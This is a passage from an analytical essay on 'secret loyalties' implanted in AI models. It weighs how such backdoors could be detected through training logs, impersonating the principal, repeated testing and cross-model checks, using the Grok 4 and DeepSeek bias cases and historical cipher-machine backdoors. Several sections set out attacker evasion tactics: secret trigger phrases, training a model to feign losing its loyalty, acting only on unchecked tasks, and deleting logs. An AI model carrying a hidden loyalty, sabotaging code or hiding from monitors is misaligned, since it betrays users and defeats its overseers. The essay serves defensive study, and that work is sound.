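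Grimes's first version also contained a mistake. To handle groups that shrink as their members die, he multiplied the elapsed time by the leak rate of the people still alive, as if the group had always been that small. In one example, the chance that the secret had already come out peaked at 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible. Within days, a critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) pointed out that statisticians had published models with changing risks in 1972. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with an integral, which adds up the rate over the whole period:

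L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(s) ds), with s running from 0 to t.

His results for groups of constant size did not change. The corrected formula is the right one for a loyalty that a team implants once, because the team's members still know about the loyalty after they finish.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) raises more basic objections. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes p look too high. But he also counted an institution's whole staff as knowing the secret, which makes p look too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately used the large numbers to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, but nobody knows which error is bigger. Hagen adds that people don't always believe a leak. The Crypto AG case fits this, since the company's former head of research named the right culprits in 1977 and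 the secret lasted another 43 years.

Hagen also objects, following the philosopher M Dentith, that none of Grimes's three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, had taken no part in the fraud he exposed at the FBI laboratory. This suggests counting the honest colleagues who might come across a loyalty as well as the people who implanted it. At an AI company today, that could mean everyone who reads training data or investigates odd results. If AI systems take over that work, there will be fewer such colleagues, and the plotters will also need fewer accomplices.

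That has not happened yet. Banerjee expects that training a loyalty into a model will be too difficult for one researcher without substantial help from AI. He thinks attackers will probably wait until they can give the job to a company's internal AI researcher. An attacker who moves sooner will need skilled people, and if the attacker is an intelligence agency, its case officers and analysts will also know about the operation.

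### Logs, training data and requests to AI assistants

Anyone who implants a loyalty has to change something that belongs to the developer, such as its training data, code or model weights. The developer can record who makes each change and when, and these records can expose an attacker even if testing the finished model reveals nothing. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, searching the training data was one way auditors discovered the planted goal.

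An early attack may leave more evidence. Banerjee imagines someone who tampers with a model in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The legitimate training in the last three months could remove the loyalty, so the attacker also has to train the model to preserve it, perhaps by pretending to have lost it. Waiting until the end would avoid this, but developers keep training their models after release, so the attacker can't be sure when training will end.

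The attacker's requests to an AI assistant might be the most revealing record. If attackers use an internal AI researcher, someone has to tell it in ordinary language, and in enough detail, what loyalty they want. Banerjee argues that a company could therefore concentrate on reading its staff's messages to its models, which will remain readable even if the models' own work becomes too complicated to follow.

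This is a good argument when the insider is careless, but a careful one could divide the job into requests that each look like normal research, or prepare the poisoned data with a model outside the company. Researchers also build models with secret loyalties for legitimate study, so a suspicious request may have an innocent explanation. The argument is weakest for senior executives, the people Banerjee worries about most. He notes that they can bypass monitoring and use versions of a model that refuse nothing. If a chief executive can delete the logs, the logs are unlikely to expose that executive unless somebody else holds a copy.

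The records of the Crypto AG operation were letters in a library and a secret history that reached the press decades later, whereas a developer's logs would be available immediately to anyone willing and allowed to read them.

### Posing as the principal

A model that gives its principal's instructions special weight has to judge who is speaking, so an investigator can pretend to be the principal. In the simplest test, the investigator sends the model the same improper request many times, hinting each time that it comes from a different person, and checks whether the model complies more often for one of them. This test would not work on a backdoored cipher machine, because its weakness is the same for everyone.

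An investigator who controls the model can make a fake request from the suspected principal more convincing. The investigator could train a copy of the model on invented documents about the principal taking over the company, or insert a line into the model's written reasoning that accepts the request as genuine. If the model then agrees to something it has refused everyone else, the investigator has evidence of the loyalty and a likely name for the principal.

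A competent attacker would expect investigators to impersonate the principal. He could train the model to act on its loyalty only when given a secret phrase, and to treat anyone who merely claims to be the principal like any other user. An investigator could then send many convincing messages in the principal's name and learn nothing. But the real principal would have to send the phrase through a system that may record it, and anyone who found it in the records could use it too. A code that changed each time would prevent reuse, but the model would have to check it. Language models are unreliable at that kind of calculation unless they run a program, which could leave another record.

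The attacker could also train a model that needs no contact with the principal and instead infers his wishes from public information, treating all messages alike. Impersonating the principal would then reveal nothing, but he could not redirect the model when his plans changed. A model trained to suspect impostors has a similar drawback, because it might also turn away the real principal, as the Russians in 1993 turned away Robert Hanssen, who had spied for them.

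A positive result could still have explanations other than an implanted loyalty. A model may comply more readily with anyone who claims to be important, or a developer may openly train its model to give the company's own instructions priority. The investigator would need to show that the suspect got more help than other people of similar rank.

### Acts that pass as mistakes

Reagan alarmed some of Crypto AG's customers by describing messages that only an eavesdropper could have read. A loyal model can serve its principal without revealing anything so specific. If it leaves a flaw in a program or recommends the wrong supplier, the victim will probably assume it made an ordinary error, as models often do.

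However, an investigator can repeat a test of a model under the same conditions, which is rarely possible with an intelligence operation. Egypt could not rerun the Camp David talks with a secure cipher to see whether the Americans would negotiate differently. Someone who suspects a model can send it the same request a thousand times, then change one word and send it a thousand times more. People have found undisclosed biases in two widely used models this way, although neither case proves that anyone implanted a loyalty.

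### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and by the next day users were posting screenshots in which it looked up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. One of them, the data scientist Jeremy Howard, asked about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

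In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's posts about the conflict, and it answered "Israel". The behaviour was inconsistent. In another user's test, the model searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, the model ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

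The Decoder reported that, in other tests, the model consulted Musk's views on abortion and immigration but not on the best type of mango. According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, the model answered no when a journalist asked whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk. This may have been true, since the system prompt that Willison got the model to print did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides.

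Willison guessed that the model looked to Musk when asked for its opinion because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer similarly suggested that the model took "you" to mean xAI's leadership. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model to rely on its "independent analysis". This changed the instructions but not the weights, so any tendency in the weights probably remained.

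Users therefore exposed the behaviour in about a day, and xAI explained it in less than a week. But these times are weak evidence of how quickly people would expose a concealed loyalty, because anyone who opened Grok 4's reasoning could see its searches. An attacker would have trained the model to hide its searches, or to rely on what it had already learned about Musk.

Users also noticed when a later version of Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. TecnoAndroid's *Grok è un caso* reports that it chose him over professional players for an American football draft. Accidents like these could help hide a real plot. If models often become biased towards their makers, a company head whose model turns out to favour him can plausibly say that nobody intended it.

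### DeepSeek and politically sensitive requests

A tilt that appears only in statistics takes more work to find. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) appeared in November, ten months after DeepSeek released the model.

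According to Cyber Daily, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote for ordinary requests had security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western competitor. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the share rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%. The 50% in the title is the largest relative increase that CrowdStrike found.

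VentureBeat also describes a web application that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a Uyghur community centre. The application stored passwords safely and had a page for administrators, but it never checked who was logging in, so anyone could enter. When the researchers made the same request for a neutral organisation, the flaw disappeared. The model refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even though its written reasoning contained a plan for a valid answer.

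A single customer could not have discovered the pattern, because flawed programs are common whatever the wording. An investigator needs about 400 programs written with each wording to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flaw rate of 27.2% from one of 19% at the usual standard of statistical significance. A security company can easily generate that many, but someone first has to think of comparing Tibet with somewhere else. The sensitive subjects were easy to guess for a Chinese model, and CrowdStrike acknowledged that this made the bias easier to prove.

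CrowdStrike did not accuse DeepSeek of sabotage. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that CrowdStrike mentioned emergent misalignment as a possible explanation. Betley and colleagues found this effect when models trained on insecure code also gave hostile answers on other subjects. Training DeepSeek's model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line might likewise have made its responses to certain names more hostile in general, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike also said that the flaws did not appear every time and that other companies' models might have similar biases.

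The details fit an accident better than a plan. A missing login check lets in criminals as easily as Chinese intelligence, while a saboteur would want a flaw that looked normal and that only they could use. But the tests can't rule out intent, because they measured what the model did, not why. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the two models together. In both, the developer's training appears to have produced an unannounced bias towards a powerful party, but neither case includes evidence that anyone caused it on purpose.

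### Comparing models from different companies

CrowdStrike's results also show the limits of comparing one company's model with another's. The gap between 19% and 16% could mean only that the competitor was slightly better at programming. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with itself gave stronger evidence, as in the Uyghur community centre test, where the researchers repeated the request for a neutral organisation. The Tibet figure is harder to interpret because the added phrase also introduced an industrial control system, which alone could have affected the code.

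Banerjee proposes giving models from several companies the same problem and having them check one another's work. This depends on only one of the models having a loyalty, and it works best where someone can verify the answer. For example, if one model rates a program as safe and two others flag a line that could let an intruder in, an engineer can look at that line.

Comparing models' answers works much less well for opinions, because companies openly design their models to differ. In early 2026, Musk and other X users compared how several chatbots answered political questions. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reports that, when asked whether President Trump was right to authorise an attack on Iran, Grok said yes and ChatGPT said no, while Gemini and Claude called the question too nuanced for either answer. xAI advertises this difference. An investigator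 who treated every disagreement as a sign of hidden loyalty would suspect all four models.

Agreement between different companies' models can also mislead, because the models might share a loyalty. Two companies might train on the same poisoned web pages, or one company's model might pick up a loyalty by training on the answers of another's. A government might also have agents in more than one company. Similarly, a cipher machine buyer who switched from Crypto AG to Omnisec could have bought another insecure device.

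Comparing models may not expose a loyalty even if only one model has it. If that model acts on its loyalty once in 100,000 tasks, the other models have to check a very large share of its work to catch it. If it recognises when other models are checking, it can wait for a task that nobody checks. If one company gets far ahead of the rest, its competitors' weaker models may not understand its model's work well enough to find the flaw.

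### Banerjee's five advantages

The comparison between companies is one of five reasons Banerjee gives for thinking that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He does not compare secret loyalties with backdoored products, and most of the advantages he lists for defenders look smaller when those two are compared.

| Banerjee's argument | Why it does not apply to accidental misalignment | Whether it applied to backdoored products |
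|---|---|---|
| Defenders can copy the attacker's method and learn what tampering looks like | There is no attacker to copy | Yes: Shumow and Ferguson recreated the Dual_EC_DRBG attack with their own key |
| The attacker's requests to an AI researcher appear in chat logs | Nobody makes a request | No, because people gave the orders to other people |
| One principal is unlikely to have compromised every company | The same difficulty could affect every company | Partly, though several cipher makers served the same governments |
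| Catching an attacker stops that attacker from trying again | The next training run may go wrong for the same reasons | Yes for individuals, much less for states |
| The list of possible principals is short | Accidental goals could be almost anything | Yes, but a name did not tell engineers where to look |

Banerjee says the first argument is weak, because he claims only that a method of implanting a loyalty might come with a way to detect it. He gives two reasons to think it could. Defenders with enough computing power can make their own loyal models by the same method and study how they differ from clean ones. The attacker will also want to check that the implanting worked, and any check that works for the attacker might work for defenders. But the attacker may be able to check with a secret phrase, just as the designer of Dual_EC_DRBG could have checked the backdoor with a key that nobody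 else had. An attacker who knows the defenders' tests can also keep adjusting the model until it passes them.

The fourth argument depends on tracing the loyalty to the person responsible. A company can dismiss a researcher who tampered with a model, and prosecutors can charge him. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence, whereas retraining after an accident might only repeat it. The prospect of punishment may also deter others from tampering, but it can't prevent accidents. Banerjee concedes that states are harder to punish or keep out, since they can break in again or recruit someone else. For example, Russia lost Aldrich Ames as a spy when he was arrested in 1994, but Hanssen was working for it again five years later.
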